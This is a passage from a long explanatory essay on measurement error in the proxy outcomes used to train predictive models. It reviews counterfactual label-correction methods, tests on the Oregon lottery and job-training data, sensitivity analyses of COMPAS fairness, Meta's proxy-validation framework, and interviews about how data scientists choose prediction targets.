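Guerdan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from known to estimated error rates to mistakes in both the error rates and the weights. The weights seem to account for much of the drop, because the unweighted version had almost the same average accuracy with known rates (68.0 per cent) as with estimated ones (67.8 per cent). Weighting added about 6 points when the rates were known, apparently because that version also used the true probabilities of treatment, but nothing when the algorithm had to estimate everything. The experiment did not vary the two sources of error separately, so the weights' share of the drop remains a guess.

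The simulation's design also favored the method. Guerdan and colleagues chose risk curves meant to satisfy the min and max anchors exactly. By the formula in their appendix, the highest risk without treatment is actually about 0.95, but this would raise the estimate of β₀ by only about 0.03. They also used the target outcomes to tune the networks' settings. In smaller simulations, RW-SL with known rates performed close to the ideal model above 500 samples and much worse at 250, while the version with estimated rates did poorly at every small sample size.

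### The Oregon lottery and a job-training programme

For more realistic tests, Guerdan and colleagues used two datasets from randomised trials. One came from Oregon, which in 2008 opened a waiting list for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and chose names by lottery. Their paper calls the programme Medicare, which is a different programme that mainly covers people over 65. About 90,000 people signed up, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's web page *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. Winners could apply for coverage but did not always get it. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) found that winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance in the following year.

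Guerdan and colleagues used data on 12,994 people from single-person households, of whom 6,189 had won the lottery. Winning was the treatment, and the target outcome was being diagnosed with a new chronic condition within a year. The models used 58 features, including health history and earlier emergency visits.

The second data set, JOBS, comes from the National Supported Work programme, which offered job training to people on low incomes. The trial included 297 people who received training and 425 who did not. Other researchers had added 2,490 untrained people from a general survey, who tended to have higher incomes and more education. The target outcome was unemployment at the end of the study, which affected 482 of the 3,212 people. The models used 17 features.

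Guerdan and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and created a proxy by flipping some of them at random. As in the simulation, they flipped only untreated people's outcomes, using the same five pairs of error rates. They also made the treated and untreated groups less alike in the training data. In Oregon, they removed winners with incomes above the federal poverty line, about 10 per cent of all winners. For JOBS, they trained on the survey group and half of the trial participants, and tested on the remaining participants.

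Each person had received only one of the two decisions, so the models' accuracy at predicting potential outcomes could not be checked. Instead, each model's estimate of the average treatment effect was compared with the effect in the original trial. The estimate is the average predicted risk with treatment minus the average predicted risk without it.

Errors on one side of that subtraction can create an effect that doesn't exist. If 30 per cent of each group has the target outcome, the true effect is zero. But if the proxy also records the outcome for 40 per cent of untreated people who don't have it, the untreated rate appears to be 58 per cent, and the treatment seems to prevent almost half of cases. The conditional proxy's estimates were likewise highly sensitive to the inserted errors in both data sets.

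With known error rates, RW-SL did about as well as a model trained on the unflipped outcomes. The unconditional models seemed to do well on the Oregon data but did poorly on JOBS. They ignore the treatment, so their estimate of its effect is always close to zero. That was nearly right in Oregon, where winning the lottery changed the rate of new diagnoses by only 1.5 percentage points, but not on JOBS, where job training reduced unemployment by 7.7 points.

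Re-weighting did not help in either data set. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their networks were flexible enough to learn the risks of all kinds of people without it, and note that Coston and colleagues found similar results with real data. In Oregon there was also little to correct, because the inserted selection removed only a tenth of the winners.

With estimated error rates, RW-SL did well when given a min anchor and the true base rate, but poorly with either pair that included a max anchor. The anchor checks had shown that no group in Oregon was certain to get a new diagnosis, and that the highest risk among winners was about 0.81. A max anchor treats the gap of 0.19 between that risk and 1 as error in the proxy. Used with a min anchor, it would therefore give a false negative rate of 0.19 for a group whose labels Guerdan and colleagues had not flipped, and every corrected risk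 in that group would be 23 per cent too high.

The abstract of an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Decision Support Under Treatment-Conditional Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2022), was more optimistic, reporting that the method kept its performance when the estimated error rates were moderately wrong. Natarajan and colleagues had also found their method fairly robust to wrong rates, but they started from equal rates and measured only accuracy. If both rates are off by the same amount in the same direction, the cut-off doesn't move, and accuracy should hardly change. The tests on Oregon and JOBS depended on the level of the predicted risks, so they are a stricter check for an organisation that needs true probabilities.

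A model can get the average effect right and still be wrong about individuals. If it predicted 0.1 for people whose risk is 0.5 and 0.5 for an equal number whose risk is 0.1, the average would be correct. The two trials therefore support the claim that RW-SL removes the average distortion caused by known errors, but the evidence that it improves individual predictions comes from the simulation.

### What randomly flipped labels can show

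Flipping labels at random produces errors that follow the error formula exactly. RW-SL reverses that formula, so a test with flipped labels checks whether the mathematics works, whether a neural network can learn from the surrogate loss, and how much a wrong anchor worsens the results. Such a test can't show whether the errors in medical bills or arrest records follow the formula.

Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are less realistic than a study of several real proxies would be. They flipped labels instead because nobody knows exactly how real proxies relate to their targets, experimenters can't vary that relation, and few randomised trials record several proxies for the same outcome.

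The Oregon data may contain measurement error that the flips leave out. The experiment treats a recorded diagnosis as the true outcome, but people with insurance may see doctors more often and so have more of their conditions diagnosed. Lottery winners had slightly more new diagnoses than the others. If this reflects better detection rather than worse health, the "target outcome" was itself a proxy whose errors depended on the treatment.

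*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random label flips with the mistakes people made when labelling CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. It divided the photographs in each true category into five groups of similar images and compared the mistakes in each group. Error rates differed between groups in the same category, whereas random flips that depend only on the category would have given them the same rates. People's mistakes therefore depended on what the particular image looked like.

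*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers tolerate label flips that are uniform or depend on the class up to a tipping point, then fail badly. When errors depended on features, accuracy fell significantly at much lower error rates, and methods designed to handle noisy labels generally failed on real data under similar conditions. The experiments concentrated errors on cases where the right label should have been clearest, which is close to a worst case. They show that a classifier that tolerates random flips may still fail with other errors, but they don't show how badly training on a typical proxy would work.

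Expert judgement offers another way to test a model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* asks clinicians whether patients whose life support was withdrawn after a cardiac arrest might have recovered with continued treatment. It then evaluates models separately on patients whose outcome is certain, using ordinary accuracy measures, and on those whose outcome is uncertain, using the clinicians' answers. Those answers are informed guesses, and the same pessimism that led to withdrawal could bias them. But they concern real patients, and using them doesn't require assuming that the missing outcomes follow a formula.

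### One pair of error rates for everyone

RW-SL lets error rates differ between decisions but assumes they are the same for everyone who received the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this assumption is unreasonable in some settings, including the care management audit they use as their motivating example.

In the hypothetical stroke example, doctors missed 60 per cent of strokes among people like Anna and 10 per cent among people like Ben. A developer who corrects both patients' scores with the average miss rate of 35 per cent will divide them by 0.65, which leaves Anna's score too low and Ben's too high.

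| | True risk | Score from the proxy | Corrected with β = 0.35 | Corrected with each person's own β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Anna's score is now closer to the truth, but Ben's has gone from nearly right to far too high. Ben still ranks first, and the gap between them has grown from 0.06 to 0.09. Correcting every score with the same pair of error rates cannot reverse a wrong ranking, because it stretches all the scores in the same way. If the hospital used a cut-off of 0.25, Ben would gain a place after the correction and Anna would still be without one.

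The surrogate loss can use error rates that vary from person to person, as in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021). For patients like Anna, the loss for a recorded stroke would be 2.5 · ℓ(1) − 1.5 · ℓ(0), so the 12 recorded strokes per 100 such patients would count as 30. For patients like Ben, it would be about 1.11 · ℓ(1) − 0.11 · ℓ(0), and 18 recorded strokes would count as 20.

The difficulty is finding the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know them the bottleneck in applying such corrections, even with only one pair of rates, and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. A model with two decisions and two groups needs four pairs, each with its own anchors.

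An organisation that can establish the true outcome for some people could estimate the error rates directly. Medical statisticians do this with a validation sample, a set of patients for whom they have both the error-prone record and an accurate measurement. They mostly want to estimate the average effect of a treatment rather than individual risks, but the error rates are useful for estimating both. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) describes a method by Shu and Yi that assumes the validation sample is a simple random one and the error rates are the same for all patients and both treatments. Guerdan and colleagues make a less strict assumption about the error rates, allowing them to differ by treatment.

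Random validation samples are hard to get because some patients don't respond and doctors order accurate tests for patients they are worried about. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) deals with a trial in which the accurate measure, parents' own answers, was available only for an unrepresentative subset of participants. It models how participants entered that subset as well as how the errors arose, which requires further assumptions about who responds.

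Even a random sample has to be large. To estimate a false negative rate of about 0.4 to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 90 patients who have the target outcome. If 5 per cent of patients have it, the hospital must check about 1,800 records for each group and each decision whose error rates might differ.

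## Testing whether a proxy is good enough

Few organisations can establish the true outcome for hundreds of people, but the others can still look for signs that a proxy is misleading. The usual test of a model, on held-out records, will not reveal these signs. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this test compares predictions with the proxy the developers constructed, so a good result shows only that the model has learned to predict the proxy.

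In the hypothetical group of 100 patients, costs were a wrong indicator of need for 13. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether costs will be high for 90 of the 100. If its 10 mistakes all concern patients about whom the proxy is also wrong, the errors cancel and the model is right about the need of 97 patients. If none of the mistakes overlap with the proxy's errors, it is right about 77. The hospital can't calculate this range because it doesn't know how many patients the proxy is wrong about. Without some limit on that number, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on costs could have any accuracy on need, from 0 to 100 per cent.

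The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home within two years if it investigates a call. Even when done correctly, testing the tool on held-out data shows only how well it predicts placement, not whether placement identifies the children who are in danger. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers had at first overestimated the tool's accuracy. They had divided the records randomly, so siblings named in the same call could end up in both the training data and the test data, and they had chosen the model's 71 features using all the records. After correcting both mistakes, they found that a new model had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a copy of the old one.

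### The Oracle Test

To separate these two issues, Chouldechova and colleagues propose imagining an oracle that knows with certainty which children the county will place. Any worry about the model that also applies to the oracle isn't about accuracy, so more data or a better algorithm won't resolve it.

They found four such concerns about their own tool. Placement is a proxy for severe maltreatment, and it may track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others because reporting and investigation rates differ. The agency also has aims other than avoiding placements, and a score that suits the hotline may be inadequate for deciding which families should receive services. The oracle would not show why the county will place a child, or whether help could prevent the placement.

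An agency can run this test before it builds anything and can compare several possible proxies. Allegheny County originally had a second score, which predicted the chance that someone would call again about a family the county had not investigated. Even a perfect forecast of later calls would include many that don't merit the agency's involvement. County leaders never accepted the score, and a county review found it was a poor guide to which calls to investigate. Placement also had the advantage that hotline staff don't make placement decisions, so they could not make the tool's predictions come true.

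The Oracle Test finds only the concerns that participants can think of, and it doesn't measure how large they are. A team that believed all sick patients have high medical costs would see nothing wrong with an oracle that predicts costs.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have more systematic criteria. Besides construct validity, they assess *construct reliability*, which is whether a measure gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to statistical bias.

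An organisation can check reliability by measuring the same thing twice. Suppose two social workers independently judge the same case files, and each misjudges 20 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68 per cent of the files, because both will judge 64 per cent correctly and 4 per cent wrongly. Lower agreement would suggest more errors or vague instructions. High agreement is weaker evidence that the judgments are accurate, because the two may share a prejudice. A poor proxy can also be perfectly reliable. For example, a patient's medical bills add up to the same total every time, even if that total is a poor measure of the patient's need.

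Validity requires several kinds of evidence. To assess *content validity*, a hospital might ask doctors whether costs leave out an important part of need, such as untreated illness. To assess *convergent validity*, it might compare costs with laboratory results, another measure of health. Costs have *predictive validity* if they predict something need should lead to, such as a later medical crisis, and *discriminant validity* if they don't mainly measure something else, such as the quality of a patient's insurance. Costs might do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so the hospital would have to judge which failures matter for choosing whom to enrol. A failure that affects one racial group more than another could matter a great deal.

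### Checking predictions against other outcomes

If an organisation records several outcomes related to the target, developers can train a model on one and test it on the others. Guerdan and colleagues call this *outcome cross-validation*. A child welfare agency could train a model to predict placement and then check whether children with high scores are more likely to have a confirmed allegation of abuse, another referral or a hospital stay. If they are, placement and the other outcomes probably share a common element, which experts can argue is danger to the child.

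The common element might also be contact with the agency. Confirmed allegations and placements both follow from investigations, so neither covers children the agency never investigated. Hospital stays are a better check because a different organisation records them, although they don't include neglect that causes no injury.

A poor result is also ambiguous, because the outcome used as a check may itself be flawed. If placement failed to predict later calls to the hotline, the county's own review would suggest that the calls were the flawed measure.

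Good average results can also hide differences between groups. The three models in the care management audit each predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well but selected very different shares of Black patients, so developers have to compare who gets selected as well as how accurate the predictions are.

### Testing for a forbidden outcome

Discriminant validity is difficult to judge because a sound model may still predict something it shouldn't measure. If pupils of different races go to schools of different quality, even a perfect forecast of success at law school would partly predict race. Coston therefore proposes a relative standard: a score should predict permitted outcomes better than forbidden ones. For a law school, the permitted outcome might be grades and the forbidden one race. For a depression tool, the forbidden outcome might be chronic pain, if developers want to be sure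 that the tool detects something other than pain.

The test resembles a placebo in a drug trial, where an effect in the placebo group would cast doubt on the drug's apparent benefit. It works as follows:

1. Choose one or more permitted outcomes and a forbidden one, and set some records aside for calibration.
2. Use those records to calibrate the score to each outcome separately. Coston uses Platt scaling, which turns a score f into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(A · f + B)), and chooses A and B to fit the outcome in question.
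3. For each person in the remaining records, calculate the loss on every outcome, such as the logarithmic loss.
4. With one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the loss on the forbidden outcome, and test whether the differences tend to be positive. With several, rank the losses for each person, and test whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse on average than it would by chance.
5. When testing several models or forbidden outcomes, use a stricter threshold for statistical significance, so that repeated attempts don't produce a pass by luck.

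The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as a permitted one. A pass is evidence against this assumption. If a model doesn't pass, it may be invalid or the sample may be too small, so Coston treats the result as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data before reconsidering the task.

With several permitted outcomes, the ranking in step 4 is more lenient than Coston's own definition, which requires the score to predict every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. Suppose there are three permitted outcomes and the forbidden one always has the third-lowest of the four losses. Its average rank is 3, which is worse than the 2.5 expected by chance. The model therefore passes, even if it always predicts the forbidden outcome better than one particular permitted outcome.

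Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. A second model used adversarial training, which trains the model to represent each applicant in a way that prevents another algorithm from predicting their race. The table shows the AUC of both models for each outcome.

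| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Final grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model passed the test for gender, which had the highest loss of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of people and the lowest for only 2.4 per cent. It did not pass for race, which had the lowest loss for 91 per cent. The model trained to hide race did not pass for race either.

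For COMPAS, the permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, itself a doubtful proxy for offending. The forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Researchers already knew that age and past offences account for most of what such tools predict, so Coston wanted to know whether the score does more than pick out young defendants. The score failed the test for age (p close to 1). For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold for the smaller of two p-values. But Coston's appendix reports a p-value near zero for the same comparison and counts it as a pass, so the result for race is best treated as unsettled. Even a clear pass would show only that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, not that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

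### When one outcome is easier to predict

There is an objection to the law-school result. About 93 per cent of the students in the data are recorded as white, and an outcome that is nearly always the same is easy to predict. Someone who knew nothing about the applicants and gave each a 93 per cent chance of being white would have an average logarithmic loss of

−(0.93 · ln 0.93 + 0.07 · ln 0.07) = 0.25.

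For an evenly split outcome such as above-median grades, the best constant forecast is 50 per cent, with a loss of 0.69. A score could therefore have a lower loss on race than on grades without containing any information about race.

Platt scaling can't remove this advantage, though Coston argues that calibration prevents it, so that the comparison reflects what the score reveals about each outcome and not how common the outcome is. If the score were pure noise, scaling would give every applicant the overall rate, which is the constant forecast. Here calibration introduces the advantage, because the uncalibrated scores are forecasts of above-median grades and centre on about 0.5, which is a poor forecast of race. Without calibration, the ordinary model passed the test for race, and its average loss was 0.03 lower on first-year grades than on race. With calibration, its loss was 0.50 higher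 on grades. Constant forecasts alone would produce a gap of 0.44.

Another of Coston's results shows the same problem. When the forbidden outcome was a high family income, which about 8 per cent of applicants had, the model failed the test, and its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92 per cent of people. But its AUC was only 0.54 for income, compared with 0.65 for final grades. A constant forecast of 8 per cent would also have a low loss for the 92 per cent of applicants without a high income, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from this result.

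Changing the loss function doesn't help. With squared error, constant forecasts produce a gap of about 0.185 between grades and race, close to the 0.19 that Coston reports. A check that used final grades in place of the forbidden outcome gave the expected result, but it could not have exposed the problem, because about half of students are above the median on each kind of grade.

The ordinary model still seems to predict race better than academic success. Its AUC for race, 0.89, is far above those for all three permitted outcomes, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. By a rough calculation from Coston's figures, the score also reduces the loss on race by a quarter to a third compared with a constant forecast, but reduces the loss on first-year grades by only about 4 per cent. These comparisons are tentative because the prepared data set lacks some records, particularly those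 of non-white applicants.

The evidence against the model trained to hide race is much weaker. Its AUC for race is 0.64, about the same as for the permitted outcomes, and the base rate could explain why it did not pass.

The COMPAS result for age is doubtful for the same reason. In the commonly used version of the data, about 21 per cent of defendants are under 25 and 45 per cent were re-arrested. Constant forecasts at these rates would have losses of 0.514 for age and 0.688 for re-arrest, a gap of about 0.17. Coston reports a gap of 0.14, so the score may improve on a constant forecast slightly more for re-arrest than for age.

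Unequal base rates can also produce a false pass, which is more dangerous. Suppose a fraud score is useless for predicting fraud, which occurs in 5 per cent of claims, but predicts the claimant's gender correctly 80 per cent of the time. If half of claimants are women, the loss is about 0.20 on fraud and 0.50 on gender, so the model passes. Comparing each loss with that of a constant forecast, as in the rough calculation above, would avoid both mistakes.

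### How much error would overturn a conclusion

When nobody knows how often a proxy is wrong, analysts can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how often it would have to be wrong to change their conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a version for tools that predict re-arrest. In their main analysis, they assume that everyone who was re-arrested had reoffended and that the records for Black defendants are correct. Under these assumptions, the records are wrong only for "hidden recidivists", White defendants who reoffended without being caught.

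Suppose police re-arrest 40 of 100 White defendants. The tool had flagged 20 of those 40 as high-risk, along with 14 of the other 60, giving a false negative rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.23. These are close to the actual COMPAS rates for White defendants (0.48 and 0.23). Now suppose 12 of the 60 reoffended without being caught. The true error rates depend on how many of those 12 the tool had flagged.

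| Hidden reoffenders flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The first and last rows are the limits. We can't use the records to narrow the range between them, because the records don't distinguish hidden reoffenders from people who did not reoffend.

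Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated by race, and some argued that the gap in error rates only reflected different re-arrest rates. If 12 per cent of White defendants had reoffended without being re-arrested, both groups would have the same reoffending rate. For most ways of distributing those 12 per cent, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger than those ProPublica found.

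The finding that COMPAS is calibrated proved fragile. On the recorded data, a standard test found no significant difference between Black and White defendants with the same score (p = 0.49). As few as 20 hidden White reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, would make the difference significant. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, it would take 30. Under another test, which measured the average racial difference across all scores, calibration could fail if 4 per cent of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail at 7 per cent however they were distributed.

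Label error could also make a well-calibrated tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that clearly overestimated White offenders' risk of re-arrest relative to Black offenders'. Of the 31,607 White offenders in the sample, 13,552 were recorded as reoffending. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught (6.9 per cent of all White reoffenders, caught or not), the tool could have been well calibrated for reoffending. Adjusting it to match the arrest records might then make it less fair as a predictor of crime.

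These numbers are for the most damaging or most helpful arrangement of errors, and nothing suggests that 20 hidden reoffenders would all have the same COMPAS score. The assumption that only White reoffenders escape arrest also fits drug offences better than violent ones, for which police often arrested White offenders at higher rates than Black ones, though Fogliato and colleagues show how to drop it. Their analysis shows that a calibration test on arrests can't support a confident claim about crime without evidence that very few reoffenders go uncaught, or that police miss both groups at similar rates. It doesn't prove that COMPAS is miscalibrated.

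### Assumptions that narrow the range

Fawkes and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis to other biases and fairness measures. The analyst draws a causal diagram, sets a limit on the amount of bias, and adds any other assumptions. Software then searches for the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. The method needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, so an auditor can use it without access to the model's features.

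When Fawkes and colleagues repeated the COMPAS analysis, their software reproduced the original limits. They then assumed that, among people of the same race, whether police catch a reoffender is unrelated to the tool's prediction. In the example, the tool flagged half of the re-arrested people, so under this assumption it would also have flagged half of the hidden reoffenders. The false negative rate is then 0.50 no matter how many reoffenders are hidden, as the middle row of the table shows.

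The one assumption that reduced a wide range to a single number is probably false, because a person's neighbourhood and past arrests may affect both the score and the chance of getting caught. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create "a false sense of security". They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, to see which ones affect the result most.

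They also trained 18 classifiers on each of a collection of benchmark data sets and compared how far different fairness measures could move. Statistical parity, which ignores the label, was the most robust. Differences in false positive and false negative rates were more fragile, and measures based on the share of flagged people who have the outcome were generally the most fragile. The ranking varied somewhat between data sets.

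Several biases together can leave a model's fairness almost entirely uncertain. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on American census records to have equal error rates in two groups. If up to 5 per cent of labels were wrong and 5 per cent of the population were missing from the data, the true difference in error rates could be the largest possible. This is again the worst case, in which all the errors could fall on one small group. For false positive and false negative rates, the range of possible values under combined biases was roughly the sum of the ranges under each bias alone. It was narrower than that sum for measures based on flagged or unflagged people.

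### Creating the errors on purpose

In a synthetic test, researchers take an outcome they trust, add errors to it, and compare the results with the original. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* did this by flipping labels in the Oregon data. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) recommends synthetic tests as an alternative to sensitivity analysis, because researchers can control the amount of error directly and aren't limited to the kinds of error in existing benchmarks.

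Sensitivity analysis usually tests a finished model against every arrangement of a given number of label errors. In a synthetic test, developers can also retrain the model on faulty labels and see what it learns, but the test covers only the errors they chose to create. Guerdan and colleagues caution that researchers often design these errors to highlight the problem their own method solves, which can make the method look better than it would in practice.

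A hospital could make the test more informative by copying the errors it expects. For example, it could take patients with thorough medical examinations, delete diagnoses mainly from those who rarely see a doctor, and check whether a model trained on the remaining diagnoses still finds the sickest patients. If the model missed them, the hospital would have good reason to distrust the proxy. Even if the model found them, the hospital would still have to show that its deletions resembled the real errors.

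### When the true outcome is known for some people

If an organisation has a better measure than the proxy for some people, it can compare the two directly. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues at Meta (2026) published a framework and free software for this purpose in *proxymate*. They call the better measure the primary outcome and write it as Y, with the proxy as Y*, which is the reverse of Guerdan and colleagues' notation. The framework has four levels of checks, each with its own corrections.

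| Level | What to check | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the people with both measures resemble the whole population? | Give under-represented people more weight |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the primary outcome for individuals? | Subtract the average error, or recalibrate |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer, such as a rate or a treatment effect? | Adjust the overall answer by the error found in the sample |
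| Domain | Is the relation stable across experiments, places or periods? | Use past cases to convert proxy results into primary ones |

A proxy can be imprecise for individuals and still be useful for estimating effects on a group. A team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affected whether customers paid, which takes at least 60 days to find out, and it had a model that predicted non-payment immediately. Darmon and colleagues checked the predicted effects against the actual ones in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The predictions were imprecise for individual customers, but the predicted effects had the same direction as the actual ones in 23 of the 27 comparisons and explained 82 per cent of the variation in the actual effects. The size of the effect in a new experiment was still hard to predict, so the team decided to use the proxy for the direction of an effect and wait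 for the actual outcome when it needed the size.

The predicted direction was still wrong in 4 of the 27 comparisons, although some of these errors may reflect noise in the actual results. That may be acceptable for a company choosing between versions of a product, but it would not justify using the same predictions to decide which individual customers to refuse.

In another case, Darmon and colleagues rejected all three candidate proxies. Meta wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were involved in scams. Expert reviewers had judged about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but most of the accounts they judged came from a queue of suspicious ones. They classed 31.9 per cent as scams. Weighting the sample to resemble the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0 per cent. With the same weights, the proxies detected between 17 and 32 per cent of scams, although one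 of them, based on human review, had agreed closely with the experts before weighting.

The order of the checks matters here. The usual correction at the estimate level, *prediction-powered inference*, is

corrected rate = proxy rate for everyone + (primary rate − proxy rate) in the sample.

One proxy gave a scam rate of 13.9 per cent for the whole platform. It was about 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the correction lowered the estimate to 10.7 per cent, which is still more than three times the weighted estimate. The correction assumes that the proxy's average error is the same in the sample as on the platform, which is unlikely when the sample consists mostly of suspicious accounts. Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy makes the estimate less accurate, because the correction adds noise from the sample.

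Even the figure of 3.0 per cent is uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few accounts with large weights. Suppose 99 of 100 reviewed accounts have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100. The usual formula for the *effective sample size*, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 4, so the 100 reviews provide about as much information as a random sample of four accounts. Meta's sample failed this check, and weighting can't make up for kinds of accounts that reviewers rarely saw.

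The company altered the published figures to protect confidential information while keeping their relative sizes, so the two cases are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring its success. Darmon and colleagues also consider the checks across experiments unreliable with fewer than five past experiments and generally stable with ten or more. Many public agencies would struggle to provide ten.

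All these comparisons treat the primary outcome as correct. If that outcome shares the proxy's errors, the proxy will look better than it is. This may happen when recorded chronic conditions are used to test costs as a proxy.

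## How data scientists and language models choose what to predict

Few studies have looked closely at how developers choose a proxy. One of them is *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, a 2019 ethnography of a corporate data science team by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas. They describe problem formulation as a negotiated translation between an organisation's broad objective and a specific prediction task. As Guerdan and colleagues recount in *Measurement as Bricolage*, the team reformulated its task repeatedly as it learned which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict, and at one point switched to a different outcome because it lacked the data for the first. A team that works this way can end up far from its original goal, even if each change seemed sensible.

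### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, between September and December 2023. Each participant first described a past project. The interviewer then presented a hypothetical project, with a list of available features and outcomes, and asked which outcome would best identify patients with high future "medical acuity" or students who were "academically at-risk". Participants later saw how well models predicted each outcome and could reconsider their choice.

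According to measurement theory, researchers should define a concept, design a way to measure it, and then collect the data. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues studied mostly started with data that someone else had collected for another purpose. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever materials are available. A data scientist picks an outcome from the records, checks it against several criteria, changes it if it falls short, and checks again.

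Interview participants considered five criteria when choosing what to predict: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, portability and resources. Predictive performance is how accurately a model can predict the outcome. Simplicity matters because someone has to explain and maintain the system. One education company considered an essay-scoring model that predicted several outcomes at once but dropped it, partly because the code was unreliable. Portability is how easily the outcome's definition transfers to other places. One participant used coarse veterinary records because many clinics could supply them. Resources include time. A participant who worked on a maths tutoring platform wanted better test scores but did not want to take more time out of the school day for testing.

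Participants were strict about some criteria and flexible about others. One required an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project, but nobody had a comparable threshold for validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy can be measured with a single number, whereas judging validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence.

This difference can lead a team to choose the wrong proxy. Suppose a hospital can predict costs with an AUC of 0.75 and a laboratory-based measure of illness with an AUC of 0.68. A team that requires an AUC of at least 0.7 will reject the laboratory measure, even if that measure follows medical need much more closely.

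### Five ways to rework a target

When an outcome failed one of the criteria, participants used five strategies to rework it.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a formulation from an earlier project | Predicting whether applicants' college grades will average above 3.0, because other admissions models do |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measuring "academic work ethic" by comparing students' grades with what their test scores would predict |
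| Swapping | Replaces the outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems as complications of diabetes |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap outcome and checks it against a better one that is rarely available | Using performance in an early online lesson to estimate reading ability |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the outcome | Revising the rules for identifying diseases in pets' records |

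*Piggybacking* saves time and makes results comparable, but it can also repeat an earlier mistake. The developer of the essay-scoring tool adopted the field's standard measure of accuracy. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave the top score of six, because middling scores were safer predictions. Some students submitted 30 or more attempts at an essay, trying to get a perfect score. The developer eventually chose a measure that gave them some chance of getting one.

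The work-ethic measure shows both the appeal and the risk of *composing*. The participant reasoned that test scores indicate what students know, so students whose grades are lower than their scores predict may not be working hard. But anything else that affects grades, such as illness or a night job, can also cause this gap. Luck can too, since a student who happened to do unusually well on the test would look lazy afterwards. The participant found that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and that the predictions matched who stayed in college and graduated. The homework finding is better evidence for the measure, because low grades make graduation less likely whatever their cause.

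*Swapping* carries the clearest danger. The participant who was modelling diabetes complications switched from heart problems, which were hard to predict, to kidney problems, which were easier. But the features included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so they may already have contained most of what the model was meant to predict. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

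*Bridging* was more careful. The reading researcher had test scores from only a small fraction of schools and used them to check a model that estimated reading ability from an early lesson. The model then helped show whether changes to the platform benefited weak readers. The check relies on schools with test scores being similar to the others, but a mistake would only have affected decisions about lesson content.

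*Refining* took 20 to 30 rounds in the veterinary project. The data scientist and a vet looked for animals that the current rules misclassified, read their clinical notes, and added or changed a rule. They stopped when the rules covered the main features of each disease, and accepted that about 10 per cent of cases might still be wrong.

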